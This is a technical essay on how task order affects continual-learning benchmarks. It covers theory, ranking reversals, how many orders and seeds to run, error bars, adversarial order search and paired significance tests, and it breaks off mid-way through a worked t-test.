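Even tasks of equal size and difficulty can give different results in different orders. Li and Hiratani (2025) explain how this happens in *Optimal Task Order for Continual Learning of Multiple Tasks*, using a linear network, which is simple enough to analyse exactly. Training that corrects the network's output on one task also changes its output on the others, in proportion to how similar the tasks' inputs are.

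Suppose a network learns three tasks, A, B and C. The correct output on each task is 1, and the network's outputs start at 0. The similarity is 0.5 between A and B, 0.5 between B and C, and 0.25 between A and C. Training on A raises the output on A to 1 and, because of these similarities, raises the output on B to 0.5 and on C to 0.25. The table shows how the outputs change under two task orders.

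| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order A, B, C: after A | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| after B | 1.25 | 1 | 0.5 |
| after C | 1.375 | 1.25 | 1 |
| Order A, C, B: after A | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| after C | 1.19 | 0.88 | 1 |
| after B | 1.25 | 1 | 1.06 |

In the order A, B, C, the final outputs miss their targets by 0.375, 0.25 and 0, and the squared errors add up to 0.203. In the order A, C, B, the sum is 0.066, about a third as much. Learning A and C has already brought the output for B to 0.88, so B needs only a small correction at the end, which does little damage to the other tasks.

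For any number of tasks, their formula for the expected final error is

error = ‖C_out^(1/2) (I − (I + U)^(−1) C_in)‖²

Here C_in is the table of similarities between the tasks' inputs, C_out is the table of similarities between their correct outputs, and I is the identity matrix. The squared double bars mean the sum of the squared entries. U is the part of C_in above the diagonal. The error depends on order because reordering the tasks moves entries into and out of U. In the example, all entries of C_out are 1.

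Li and Hiratani derive two rules from this formula. Tasks should run from the least typical to the most typical, and consecutive tasks should be dissimilar. They applied the formula to five tasks in a chain, where each task resembles its neighbours most. Learning them in chain order was consistently among the worst of the 120 orders, and the worst order had about seven times the error of the best. They also tested the rules on sequences of two-class tasks made from three image datasets, and on average both rules beat random ordering.

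The theory assumes that the network is linear and trains on each task once, to completion. The image experiments suggest that the rules hold more widely, but only for short sequences in which the model is given each task's identity. The rules also require examples from every task in advance, so they are more useful for explaining a result than for running a system whose tasks arrive unannounced.

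Bell and Lawrence had already found by experiment, contrary to their expectation, that networks forget less when neighbouring tasks are dissimilar. They measured distances between tasks and compared the shortest and longest routes through all of them. On their striped patterns, the longest route led to 5.6 points less forgetting than the shortest. With a distance based on how sharply the error on one task rises when the network starts to learn another, the longest route also did better than the shortest on all four datasets they tried, but it was significantly better than a random order only on handwritten digits. The gap between the two routes was 10.5 points with five tasks from CIFAR-10 and 3.5 points with ten tasks from CIFAR-100, so order may matter less in longer sequences, although the dataset changed too.

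In *Are Greedy Task Orderings Better Than Random in Continual Linear Regression?*, Tsipory, Levinstein and colleagues (2025) give a geometric reason why task order matters. They study linear regression and assume that some set of weights, the joint solution, solves every task. Full training on a task moves the weights to the nearest point that solves it. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared distance to the joint solution then falls by the square of the distance moved. A task unlike the previous ones moves the weights further and so brings them closer to the joint solution.

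A greedy order exploits this by always choosing the task on which the model has the largest error, or the one that would move the weights furthest. On 50 regression tasks and on 50 two-class tasks from CIFAR-100, greedy orders beat random ones. But Tsipory and colleagues also constructed collections of tasks on which a greedy order that visits each task once fails. Its average error stays above a fixed level however many tasks there are, while the error for random orders shrinks towards zero as the sequence grows. Letting the greedy order repeat tasks removes this failure, as does switching to random choices once the weight changes become small.

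The preference for dissimilar neighbours applies to the average over all tasks at the end of training. Tsipory and colleagues point out that similar neighbours may be better for someone who needs good predictions on each task as soon as it arrives. They use this to explain why earlier studies favoured similar neighbours. Some of those studies trained a separate model for each task, so forgetting was impossible and only transfer to the next task mattered.

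Task difficulty may also explain the differences, but the evidence is weaker. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Sequence Transferability and Task Order Selection in Continual Learning*, found that across random orders, a method's average accuracy correlates with how easily its model transfers to each next task. They suggest learning harder tasks first, citing earlier work in which transfer from hard tasks to easy ones tends to go well. *A continual learning survey* tested the opposite idea, that networks should learn easy tasks first. On Tiny ImageNet, another set of photographs, some methods did slightly better with the easy tasks first and others with the hard tasks first, and the survey concluded that the effect of order was insignificant.

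Li and colleagues show how easily an explanation based on task similarity can go wrong. They scanned 300 ways of summarising the distances between consecutive driving tasks and kept one that correlated well with the results. That summary mainly reflected how early the urban merge task appeared, and the position of that task predicted the results better than the summary did. Computing the distances from acceleration instead of speed reversed the sign of the correlation.

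### Does the order change which method wins?

People who say that task order matters may mean any of several things. Suppose method X beats method Y by 5 points under one order and loses by 5 under another. If rerunning the same order typically changes a score by 1 point, the order affects which method is better. If a rerun typically changes it by 6 points, the reversal may be chance. If X instead wins by 5 points under both orders, but both methods score 20 points lower under the second, the order changes the scores but not the gap between the methods.

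There is good evidence that task order can shift the scores of all methods without changing which one scores best. In the survey's experiments, the same two methods led under all three orders of iNaturalist, and a different pair did so on Tiny ImageNet. *Attention-Spectrum Regularization for Replay-Free Continual Multimodal LLMs* (2026) compares its own method with one competitor on ten types of questions about images. Its method had higher average performance and less forgetting under all four orders tested.

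Task order affects some methods' scores more than others. *MedCL-Bench* (2026) tested methods on biomedical tasks in eight orders, and unprotected fine-tuning was among those whose final performance varied most. Fine-tuning also varied more in the driving study, where its current-task distance error changed by 8.3 metres between the best and worst orders, compared with 5.8 metres for dark experience replay.

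Reversals in ranking need more caution. In the driving study, the ranking of the four methods reversed completely between two task orders that differ only in their last two tasks. The table gives the current-task distance errors in metres, averaged over three runs.

| Order | Fine-tuning | Dark experience replay | SyReM | GSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urban merge, highway merge, intersection, roundabout | 8.25 | 6.17 | 7.17 | 6.08 |
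| Urban merge, highway merge, roundabout, intersection | 4.98 | 6.67 | 6.55 | 8.00 |

The order cannot have caused this reversal, because most of the error comes from the urban merge, which the networks learned first in both sequences. The reversal came from chance variation in that stage. Standard deviations over the three runs reached 3.7 metres, larger than any gap between methods ranked next to each other.

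A lead of several standard deviations may still be luck. When the order was urban merge, intersection, highway merge and roundabout, SyReM led by 3.65 standard deviations. With the last two tasks swapped, dark experience replay led by 1.10. SyReM's lead under the first order came mostly from its error on the urban merge, which was 10.7 metres compared with 21.5 to 24.8 for the other methods. Three runs are too few to estimate how much the error varies at such an erratic stage.

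If the ranking of methods depended on task order, the interaction shares in the variance table would be larger than training noise alone could produce. By the formula for chance, noise would give the interaction 5.8% of the variation in current-task distance error, and its actual share was 11.3%. With the first stage left out, the expected share was about 18.7% and the actual share was 20.2%, so after the first task this measure gives hardly any sign that different methods suited different orders. The excess was larger for the miss rate, with an actual share of 24.3% against an expected share of about 17.7%.

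Some of the interaction in the first stage may be real. Across all runs that started with the urban merge, the average error on that task was 17.6 metres for dark experience replay and 18.5 for SyReM, compared with 23.6 for GSM and 26.4 for fine-tuning. Li and colleagues suggest that replaying stored records helps even while the network is still learning its first task.

Masana and colleagues provide the clearest evidence for a genuine change in ranking. They compared replay alone with replay plus elastic weight consolidation, with either ten or fifty classes in the first task. The table gives final accuracy in percent, with the standard deviation over ten runs.

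| | Ten classes first | Fifty classes first |
|---|---|---|
| Replay alone | 37.9 ± 2.1 | 39.0 ± 1.7 |
| Replay with elastic weight consolidation | 28.1 ± 2.2 | 42.9 ± 1.5 |

The penalty lowers accuracy by almost 10 points when the first task is small and raises it by about 4 when the first task is large. With ten runs each, chance is an unlikely explanation for either difference. A plausible reason is that weights are worth protecting after training on fifty classes but not after training on ten. The comparison changes how the classes are divided into tasks as well as the starting point, so it doesn't isolate the effect of order. But order could matter in the same way for any sequence of unequal tasks, because it decides whether a large or small task comes first.

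## How many task orders and seeds are needed, and how should the spread be reported?

With a fixed number of training runs, the average is most precise when every run uses a different task order. Ten orders with one seed each estimate a method's typical accuracy much better than one order with ten seeds, although the ten seeds will show a smaller spread and look more convincing. The number of orders needed depends on how much the method's accuracy varies between orders. Published work often uses three orders, which is usually too few even to measure that variation.

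### Orders in the outer loop, seeds in the inner loop

The experiment is a set of nested loops:

```
for each of K task orders:
    for each of S seeds:
        for each method:
            train through the tasks in this order, with this seed
            fill in the accuracy matrix and compute the score
```

The outer loop draws K task sequences at random from all possible sequences. The inner loops train every method S times on each sequence, for K × S runs per method. Even with the sequence fixed, the seed controls the randomness of training. *Understanding Imbalanced Forgetting in Rehearsal-Based Class-Incremental Learning* (2026) runs every combination of sequence, replay rule and seed, and its seed also sets the starting weights of each new output unit and the choice of old images to replay.

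A score therefore adds up the method's average over all orders, the effect of the particular order, and training noise. Li and colleagues use the law of total variance to separate the effect of order from the noise:

total variance = average variance among reruns of one order + variance among the orders' expected scores

The two parts are the seed variance and the order variance. Repeating a single order, as they point out, estimates only the seed variance. The average of all K × S runs has

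variance of the mean = order variance / K + seed variance / (K × S)

Each run has its own training noise, which averages out over all K × S runs. The S runs on one order share that order's effect, so order effects average out only over the K orders. The standard error is the square root of the variance of the average accuracy, and it gives the typical distance between that average and the true average over all orders and seeds.

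Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 3 points across task orders and 1 point across seeds, and there is enough compute for ten runs.

| Orders | Seeds per order | Variance of the mean | Standard error | Standard error if all ten runs count as independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.9 + 0.1 = 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 2 | 1.8 + 0.1 = 1.9 | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 5 | 4.5 + 0.1 = 4.6 | 2.1 | 0.8 |
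| 1 | 10 | 9.0 + 0.1 = 9.1 | 3.0 | 0.3 |

The last column shows the standard error a researcher would typically get by dividing the standard deviation of the ten scores by √10. This estimate is correct only when all ten orders differ. With one order, it understates the error about tenfold. Averaging the seeds within each order first, then treating the K averages as the data, corrects the problem. Extra seeds can't make up for too few orders, since two orders with unlimited seeds would still have a standard error of 2.1.

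The relative size of the two variances differs between experiments. In the driving study, order accounted for about a quarter to over 90% of the variation, depending on the measure. But using many orders never makes the average less precise. If order had no effect, all four designs in the table would have the same standard error of 0.3.

The one reason to economise on orders is that a new order may need extra work, such as retraining the joint models for each stage. If preparing an order takes c times as much compute as a run, the most efficient number of seeds per order is

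S = (seed standard deviation / order standard deviation) × √c

Ten joint models process about five and a half times as much data as one continual run without replay. With the standard deviations above, S is √5.5 / 3, or about 0.8, so one seed per order is still best. If seeds and orders caused equal variation, S would be 2.3.

### What repeated seeds are for

Separating the variance due to task order from the variance due to seed requires running several seeds on the same order. Suppose the averages over three seeds per order have a variance of 9.3, and reruns of the same order with different seeds have a variance of 1. The variance of the averages includes a third of the seed variance, so the order variance is about 9.3 − 0.3 = 9. Showing that one particular order is harder than another also requires repeated seeds.

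Sometimes the application fixes the task order. For example, a system that learns from photographs year by year will only see them in chronological order. Variance across orders is then irrelevant, and that one order with many seeds is the right design.

Running several seeds per order also reveals unstable training. *PatchAdaNet* (2026) tests two versions of a method with 15 seeds each and a fixed class order. On CIFAR-100, the version built on a convolutional network scored between 17.9% and 28.5%, while the version built on a transformer scored between 29.3% and 32.9%. One seed per order would still have given a valid average for the unstable version, but it would not have shown how much of the variation came from the seed rather than the order. A reasonable compromise is to run ten orders with one seed each, then rerun two or three of those orders with a few more seeds.

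Recent papers often don't vary task order and seed together. *TASSO* (2026), on models that connect images and text, trains on one sequence of tasks with seven seeds. It reports a mean accuracy of 85.74% with a standard deviation of 0.19 under the heading of statistical significance. Those runs show that the result is repeatable on that sequence, but they provide no evidence about any other. *CART* (2026) uses five seeds on its original order of six tasks, then one seed on each of three orders (the original, its reverse and one random order). Comparing the spread across seeds with the spread across orders would give a rough idea of the order variance, but three orders are few, and only one of them was drawn at random.

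### Standard deviation, standard error and confidence interval

The number after a "±" can mean several things. Lai and colleagues tested L2P, which adapts a pretrained network through small learned inputs called prompts, on CUB, a set of photographs of 200 bird species. Under three random class orders, its lowest score was 66.18%, its highest 68.56% and its mean 67.25%, so the remaining score must have been 67.01%. The same three scores give three different error bars:

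| Error bar | Question it answers | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | How far does the score on a single order typically fall from the average? | 1.2 |
| Standard error | How far does an average of three orders typically fall from the average over all orders? | 0.7 |
| 95% confidence interval | Which values for the average over all orders fit these data? | ±3.0, or about 64 to 70 |

Collecting more orders shrinks the standard error and the interval, but the standard deviation settles at a fixed value because it describes how much the method varies. Lai and colleagues report 0.99 for these three scores because they divide the sum of squared deviations by three instead of two. Dividing by one less than the number of scores corrects for estimating the mean from the same data. This correction matters most for small samples, and for *TASSO*'s seven runs it would only raise the standard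 deviation from 0.19 to 0.20.

A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure that captures the true average in 95% of experiments. For a small number of roughly normal scores, the standard choice is the t-interval, which extends the following number of standard deviations on either side of the mean:

| Independent scores | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-width, in standard deviations | 9.0 | 2.5 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.5 |

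The interval is so wide for three scores because they give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. If the scores are normally distributed, the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from half to six times the measured one. With ten scores, the range narrows to between 0.7 and 1.8 times.

These half-widths help in choosing how many orders to run. If the standard deviation is 3 points for orders and 1 for seeds, single runs have a total standard deviation of 3.2. Three orders then give an interval of about ±7.9 points, five give ±3.9, ten give ±2.3, twenty give ±1.5 and about forty give ±1. Some methods need far fewer. RanPAC, which builds a classifier on pretrained features, scored between 89.34% and 89.75% on the same three kinds of random order in Lai and colleagues' bird experiment, an interval of ±0.6. A researcher can run five orders, estimate the standard deviation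 and then work out how many more to run. Comparing two methods usually takes fewer orders than estimating either average precisely, since both methods can use the same orders.

Mislabelled error bars are common. Tsipory and colleagues call their bands of ±1 standard error confidence intervals, but such a band contains the true average only about two times in three with ten repeats, and 58% of the time with three. Even a correctly labelled interval reflects only the randomness that the experiment varied. *PatchAdaNet* reports an interval of 65.5% to 66.3% on CIFAR-10 from 15 seeds on one class order, so the interval applies only to the average on that order.

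Someone who will run L2P once, on one unpredictable order, needs a prediction interval rather than a confidence interval. The prediction interval adds the variability of a single order to the uncertainty of the mean. For the three bird scores it is about ±6.0 points, twice as wide as the confidence interval. A clear report therefore states the type of error bar and what varied, for example "67.3 ± 3.0, 95% t-interval over 3 random class orders with one seed each".

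### Bootstrap intervals and bands on curves

The bootstrap estimates a confidence interval without assuming that scores are normally distributed. *MedCL-Bench* uses it on eight task orders. Each resample draws eight orders with replacement from the original eight, so some can appear more than once and others not at all, and averages their scores. After thousands of resamples, the middle 95% of the averages is the interval.

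The resampling has to match how the researcher collected the data. If several seeds share a task order, each draw should take a whole order with all its seeds, because drawing single runs wrongly treats them as independent. Li and colleagues were right to resample only the reruns, because they had covered every possible order of their tasks and the choice of orders therefore added no uncertainty.

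With few orders, bootstrap intervals are too narrow. A resampled average always lies within the range of the observed scores, and three scores all fall on the same side of the distribution's median a quarter of the time. If the distribution is symmetric, its median is also its mean, so a bootstrap interval from three orders misses the true mean in at least 25% of experiments, regardless of the number of resamples. With eight orders, the bootstrap interval is typically about three quarters as wide as the t-interval, so the t-interval is safer at that size unless the scores are clearly skewed.

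*MedCL-Bench* also reports the standard deviation across orders as a measure of each method's sensitivity to order. This standard deviation includes training noise unless each order's score is averaged over many seeds.

Plots of seen-task accuracy often have a shaded band around each curve, which may show any of these kinds of spread. The band describes each step separately, so a 95% band doesn't have a 95% chance of containing the whole true curve. Bands over shuffled orders can also be wide at the start because first tasks differ in difficulty, which affects every method alike. Overlapping bands therefore don't show that two methods perform equally well. The error bar for a summary such as average incremental accuracy should be the spread of the summary values computed for each run. Averaging the widths of the band gives a different number, because accuracies at successive steps of one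 run don't rise and fall exactly together.

### The habit of seed 1993

Much class-incremental research still uses the single class order that seed 1993 produces in the 2016 *iCaRL* code. For example, *Stable Routing for Mixture-of-Experts in Class-Incremental Learning* (2026) and *Visual Branch is What You Need for CLIP-based Class-Incremental Learning* (2026) both use it for their main results.

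Using one fixed task order has the advantage that results from separate papers concern exactly the same tasks. But because K = 1, every published accuracy includes the full effect of that order, and averaging over hundreds of papers doesn't reduce it. Comparisons between methods are affected less, because much of the effect is common to all of them. However, researchers have spent ten years designing and adjusting methods on the same sequence, which probably favours methods that happen to suit it.

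Switching to random orders can make a method look worse than its competitors even when it is no worse. *Always Be Dreaming* (2021) shuffles the classes for every run, and only its best class order matched the results that an earlier paper had reported. It argues that shuffling represents performance better than a fixed order does, while accepting that both approaches have merit.

In their appendices, the two 2026 papers rerun one dataset with the seeds 1993 to 1997 and report the mean and standard deviation. This is a clear improvement, although five orders still leave an interval of 1.2 standard deviations on either side of the mean, and one of the five is the order used in the main experiments. *Visual Branch is What You Need for CLIP-based Class-Incremental Learning* also varies the seed of a random layer in its network while keeping the class order fixed, which separates the two sources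 of variation. A paper can keep seed 1993 for comparison with older work and also report the average over ten new orders.

### Ninety arrangements of six classes

Lai and colleagues, in an ICLR 2026 paper, argue that drawing three to five class orders at random misrepresents a method, and that a few deliberately chosen orders work better. To test this on every possible order, they used only six classes, split into three tasks of two. This gives 90 arrangements (15 ways to pair the classes times 6 ways to order the pairs). They trained methods on all 90, using CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-R, a set of drawings, paintings and other renditions of objects. As described, each arrangement contributes one score, so the spread among the 90 includes some training noise.

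They compared the 90 scores with the scores from three random arrangements, drawn with the seeds 0, 42 and 1993. They also compared them with their own protocol, EDGE, which builds its three arrangements as follows:

1. Convert each class name into a list of numbers with the text half of CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, and compute how similar every pair of classes is.
2. Build a hard arrangement by putting similar classes in the same task, then ordering the tasks so that each new one resembles the earlier ones as little as possible.
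3. Build an easy arrangement by spreading similar classes over different tasks and placing similar tasks next to each other.
4. Add one random arrangement, and report the mean and standard deviation of the three.

Building a sequence of 100 classes in ten tasks takes about half a second. The table gives the lowest and highest final accuracy, in percent, on the six CIFAR-100 classes. HiDe-Prompt is another prompt-based method, and DER adds a new copy of the network for each task.

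| Method | All 90 arrangements | Three random | EDGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2P | 71.8 to 92.5 | 83.8 to 87.3 | 72.8 to 92.0 |
| HiDe-Prompt | 72.5 to 91.2 | 79.7 to 90.7 | 73.0 to 90.8 |
| RanPAC | 98.5 to 98.8 | 98.7 to 98.8 | 98.7 to 98.8 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 12.5 to 39.0 | 26.2 to 27.5 | 12.5 to 28.2 |
| DER | 16.8 to 45.5 | 24.2 to 34.2 | 26.4 to 41.3 |

EDGE nearly always comes closer than random sampling to the true extremes, though not for DER's lowest score. To compare whole distributions, Lai and colleagues fitted a normal curve to each set of three scores and measured how many points of accuracy one would have to shift to turn it into the true distribution. EDGE was closer in 19 of 23 combinations of method and dataset, equally close in three and farther in one. For CODA-Prompt on ImageNet-R, the distance fell from 9.85 to 2.37. They also ranked the six pretrained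 methods by lowest score, highest score and stability. Summed over both datasets, the ranks from EDGE were off by 8 places and those from random sampling by 22.

EDGE's advantage shrinks as the random sample grows. Random sampling needed five or six runs to match EDGE's three, and the two protocols converged at around ten to twenty runs. The rankings also cover only extremes and stability, which EDGE is designed to find. Lai and colleagues did not report whether EDGE ranks methods better by average accuracy.

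The paper's description of random sampling as biased is also misleading. The mean of a few random orders is correct on average, and the paper reports that it overestimates some methods and underestimates others, as noise would. The reported standard deviations are too small, but partly because the paper divides the sum of squared deviations by three instead of two. For normal scores, this gives about 72% of the true value on average. The gap between the lowest and highest of three random scores is typically about a third of the gap among all 90, even when the sample is representative.

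### Does a reliable mean take 20,000 orders?

Lai and colleagues also argue mathematically that random sampling is impractical. They calculate that, for 100 classes in ten tasks, estimating the mean accuracy to within 10 percentage points with 95% confidence takes roughly 20,000 random orders. If that were right, nearly every published average would be too imprecise to be useful.

The standard result for this problem is Hoeffding's inequality. For L random scores between 0 and 1, it limits the chance that their average misses the true mean by ε or more:

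chance of a miss ≤ 2 × exp(−2Lε²)

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 and ε to 0.1 gives L = ln(2/0.05) / (2 × 0.01), or about 184. The number of possible orders does not appear in this formula, much as the precision of an opinion poll depends on how many people answer and hardly at all on the size of the country.

Lai and colleagues' condition is instead

L × (N − L) / (N − 1) ≥ ln(2N/δ) / (2ε²)

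where N is the number of possible orders and δ is the allowed chance of a miss, here 0.05. The N inside the logarithm comes from a single step in their proof. They first derive a bound on the chance of a miss that has no such logarithm. They then require this chance to be at most δ/N, so that they can add up the failure chances of N separate statements, a technique called a union bound. But there is only one statement to prove, that the sample mean is close to the true mean, so the step is unnecessary. Leaving it out brings the figure back to about 184. Even with the step, 10^92 possible orders would give about 10,800. The larger figure comes from replacing the number of orders with an approximation that is far too high, around 10^157.

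The left-hand side has a problem too. It falls to zero when L equals N, so the condition fails even for a researcher who has measured every order and knows the mean exactly. In the paper's experiment with 90 arrangements, the left side never exceeds 23 and the right side is 409, so no number of runs would satisfy the condition.

Hoeffding's figure of 184 orders is very cautious because it allows scores anywhere between 0% and 100%, and real scores vary much less. With a standard deviation of 3.2 points, three random orders give a 95% interval of ±7.9, which is inside the 10-point tolerance. But 10 points is too coarse for most comparisons, and narrowing the interval to ±1 takes forty orders.

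According to a second theorem, including the two extreme orders cuts the number of orders needed to about 50 when their scores are 10 points apart. Most of the reduction comes from assuming that all scores fall within those 10 points. Under the same assumption, Hoeffding's inequality lowers the number of random orders needed from 184 to two.

### Does an average with chosen extremes estimate the typical order?

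A small random sample of task orders often misses the extremes. The chance that n random orders all avoid the worst 5% is 0.95^n, so three orders include at least one of them only 14% of the time, and ten orders 40% of the time. It takes 59 orders for a 95% chance of including one of the worst 5%, and 299 for one of the worst 1%.

EDGE is good at finding unusually hard and easy task orders. Lai and colleagues ran L2P on 600 random orders of the bird photographs. Only six scored below EDGE's hard order (58.5%), and none scored above its easy order (72.3%). One run on the hard order was therefore enough to find a case among about the worst 1% of orders.

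Averaging an easy order and a hard order with a random one can give a misleading mean. Suppose most orders give about 80%, the easy order gives 84% and the hard order gives 60%. The mean of the three scores is about 74.7%, which is well below the typical score and well above the worst one. The proof of the second theorem assumes that such an average equals the true mean in expectation, which holds only if the two extremes lie equally far above and below the true mean.

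Lai and colleagues' data suggest that scores across task orders often aren't normally distributed. They describe the distribution as nearly normal, but they ran the normality tests after a Box–Cox transformation, which raises the scores to whatever power makes them look most normal. A power of 1 would leave the shape unchanged. For L2P on CIFAR-100 the power was 11.9, and for *iCaRL* it was 7.2. Powers that large are needed when the scores have a long tail of low values, which puts the typical order nearer to the best than to the worst. L2P's three random orders all scored above 82.2%, the midpoint between its true best and worst scores.

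On full-size benchmarks, the means from EDGE and from three random orders differed by at most 1.8 points across 36 combinations of method and dataset. The standard deviations differed much more. For L2P on the bird photographs, the standard deviation was 0.99 with random sampling and 6.68 with EDGE, and the EDGE figure is too large to describe ordinary variation. When the random score falls midway between the easy and hard ones, a normal curve fitted to the three puts 11% of all orders below the hard one. In the 600-order test, the real share was 1%, so EDGE overstated the standard deviation nearly twofold.

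It makes sense to report EDGE's hard and easy scores in separate columns and to compute the mean and its interval from random orders. EDGE's hard order is also not guaranteed to be hard. For the method MOS on CIFAR-100, the worst of three random orders scored slightly lower than any order EDGE found. Class names can also be a poor guide to how things look. On a set of skin-lesion images, name similarity had a correlation of only 0.28 with image similarity. Replacing each name with a short visual description written by GPT-5 raised the correlation to 0.65.

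### Searching for the worst order

The score on the worst task order is useful when a single bad sequence could do harm, as in a driving system, but it depends on how many orders are sampled. If scores are normally distributed, the lowest of three is on average 0.85 standard deviations below the mean, and the lowest of ten is 1.5 below. Testing a method on more orders will therefore make it look less robust, so worst scores are comparable only between methods run on the same orders. The lowest run is also likely to combine a hard order with an unlucky seed, so it is worth rerunning that order with a few new seeds before calling it the worst.

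Chen, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *CLDyB*, look for hard sequences by testing the methods themselves. They start from 26 datasets with 2,403 classes in total and build a sequence one task at a time:

1. Assemble candidate tasks of 20 classes that the current networks find hard to tell apart.
2. Group the candidates by which networks they trouble, and keep a varied selection.
3. Train on candidates and look one task further ahead with Monte Carlo tree search, a technique that tries out random continuations and concentrates on the promising ones.
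4. Choose the task that gives the highest forgetting minus learning accuracy, train on it, and repeat.

One study searched for ten-task sequences that were hard for five methods together, then tested four more methods on them. Across all nine, final accuracy was 26% lower than on random sequences. The search picks the tasks as well as their order, so this figure measures more than the effect of order.

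Chen and colleagues also argue that hard sequences rank methods more reliably. They ranked seven methods on randomly ordered tasks from held-out datasets. This ranking had a correlation of 0.96 with the ranking on hard sequences and 0.64 with the ranking from published CIFAR-100 results. Much of the difference comes from one method, plain replay, which was last in the published results and fourth on the held-out tasks. The published results came from separate papers with different settings, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of hard sequences.

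Separate searches for each method's hard task sequences turned up different weaknesses. Two methods, one that averages weights over time and one that penalises changes to them, did worst when successive tasks were very different, while two replay methods did worst when tasks were similar. So a single hard order, such as the one EDGE builds from class names, can't be the worst case for all of them. But separate searches give each method a different test, and each step of a search requires training on many candidate tasks. Chen and colleagues define a method's robustness as its mean final accuracy over several of its own hard sequences. This averages only bad cases, so it shouldn't replace the average over random orders.

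### Balancing the first task

In the driving study, which task came first accounted for at least 90% of the order effect, and ten random orders of ten tasks will usually start with some tasks more than once and others never. Li and colleagues therefore recommend balancing the starting tasks when there are too many orders to try them all, which avoids favouring easy or hard orders. With ten tasks and ten orders, each task comes first once, and the rest of each sequence is random.

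Balancing which task comes first removes the variance between first tasks from the error of the mean. Suppose the first task accounts for 90% of the order variance in the example with standard deviations of 3 for orders and 1 for seeds. Balancing then leaves only 0.9 of the order variance of 9 in the error, so the standard error of ten balanced runs is √((0.9 + 1)/10), or about 0.44, compared with 1.0 for ten random orders. The gain is smaller if the first task accounts for less of the order variance.

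Li and colleagues also ask researchers to state which distribution of task orders their average covers. Balancing suits an average in which every task is equally likely to come first, but an application might call for other weights, for instance if a system will almost always begin with its largest dataset. When Li and colleagues gave more weight to orders that placed the small urban merge task early, SyReM's average current-task error rose from 2.33 to 3.01 metres, although the ranking of the four methods did not change.

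After balancing, the usual error bar is too large. The standard deviation of the ten scores still includes the differences between first tasks, so dividing it by √10 gives roughly 1.0 again and doesn't reflect the improvement from balancing. Running two random orders for each first task, twenty in all, solves this because the differences within each pair measure the remaining variation.

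## How can one tell that one method is better than another?

The most reliable way is to run both methods on the same task orders and seeds, subtract one score from the other on each order, and test whether the differences are too consistent to be chance. With few orders, the common exact tests can't reach significance, however large the gap. A significant result applies only to what the experiment varied, usually the order of one fixed set of tasks.

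### Why every method should get the same orders

Suppose methods X and Y each have a score on every order. Write x and y for how far their scores on one order lie above or below their own averages. The difference between the scores then lies x − y away from its average, and

(x − y)² = x² + y² − 2xy

Averaging each term over all orders gives

variance of the difference = variance of X + variance of Y − 2 × covariance of X and Y

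The covariance is the average of x times y. It is positive when the task orders that raise X's score also tend to raise Y's. Runs on unrelated orders have zero covariance, so pairing the runs by task order lowers the variance of the difference in scores by twice the covariance.

In the earlier example, scores had a standard deviation of 3 points across orders and 1 point across seeds, so each method's scores have a variance of 9 + 1 = 10. If both methods use the same orders and every order shifts them equally, the covariance is 9, and the difference has a variance of 10 + 10 − 18 = 2. With separate orders, the variance would be 20. With ten shared orders, the standard error of the average difference is 0.45 points. Matching that precision with separate orders would take 100 orders per method.

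Pairing removes only the variation that affects both methods in the same way. If task orders that raise one method's accuracy tend to lower the other's, the covariance is negative, and the differences vary more than they would if each method were run on its own independently drawn orders. The paired test is still the right one, because an unpaired test on shared orders omits the negative covariance and underestimates the standard error of the difference.

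In the driving study, Li and colleagues split the variation into parts, which gives a rough idea of how much pairing can help. Subtracting two methods' scores on the same order removes the order's general effect but leaves the interaction between method and order, as well as the training noise. For current-task distance error, about 28% of the variation among one method's runs would remain, or about 74% if the first stage is excluded. The interaction was far larger than the difference between methods. Each of the four methods had the lowest average error on at least three of the 24 orders.

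Sharing seeds usually helps less than sharing orders, because two runs with the same seed soon diverge.

### Ten biomedical tasks in eight orders

*MedCL-Bench* has a paired design and reports the score for every order, so readers can run the tests themselves. It trains T5-base, a medium-sized language model, on ten biomedical datasets in sequence. The tasks include answering questions, checking scientific claims and finding relations between drugs or genes in text. Each dataset supplies at most 1,000 training and 500 test examples.

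The benchmark compares eleven strategies, including sequential fine-tuning and joint training. The researchers fixed eight task orders in advance and used them for every strategy. The table gives final accuracy in percent for four strategies. GEM is Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's gradient episodic memory. TCL trains a small set of parameters for each task and freezes the rest of the network. Replay stores five examples per task, and L2 penalises any change in the weights from their values after the previous task.

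| Order | GEM | TCL | GEM − TCL | Replay | L2 | Replay − L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69.77 | 70.26 | −0.49 | 58.05 | 53.31 | +4.74 |
| 2 | 71.35 | 70.27 | +1.08 | 61.93 | 61.42 | +0.51 |
| 3 | 70.88 | 70.62 | +0.26 | 62.57 | 61.03 | +1.54 |
| 4 | 71.10 | 70.63 | +0.47 | 63.55 | 55.73 | +7.82 |
| 5 | 71.17 | 71.14 | +0.03 | 58.11 | 51.86 | +6.25 |
| 6 | 72.06 | 71.37 | +0.69 | 58.79 | 57.33 | +1.46 |
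| 7 | 66.83 | 70.18 | −3.35 | 58.87 | 62.19 | −3.32 |
| 8 | 73.69 | 69.75 | +3.94 | 60.89 | 69.89 | −9.00 |
| Mean | 70.86 | 70.53 | +0.33 | 60.35 | 59.10 | +1.25 |

GEM beats TCL on six of the eight task orders, and replay beats L2 on six. Neither lead is secure, because GEM and replay each lose by a large margin on the other two orders.

The effect of pairing varies widely here. For replay and L2, whose scores have a correlation of 0.35, pairing lowers the variance of the difference by 23%. For GEM and TCL it lowers the variance by only 4%, because TCL's scores hardly depend on the order (their standard deviation is 0.5 points) and there is little shared variation to cancel. For GEM and Adapter, a strategy that also trains small added modules in a frozen network, the correlation is −0.44 and pairing raises the variance by 17%.

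### Three tests on the same differences

All three standard tests use the column of differences to calculate how often chance alone would produce an average at least as far from zero. This frequency is the p-value, and researchers usually call a result significant when it is below 0.05. The p-values here are two-sided, so they count average differences in favor of either method.

**The paired t-test** works as follows for GEM and TCL:

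1. Average the eight differences, which gives 0.33 points.
2. Compute their standard deviation, 2.00.
3. Divide it by √8 to get the standard error, 0.71.
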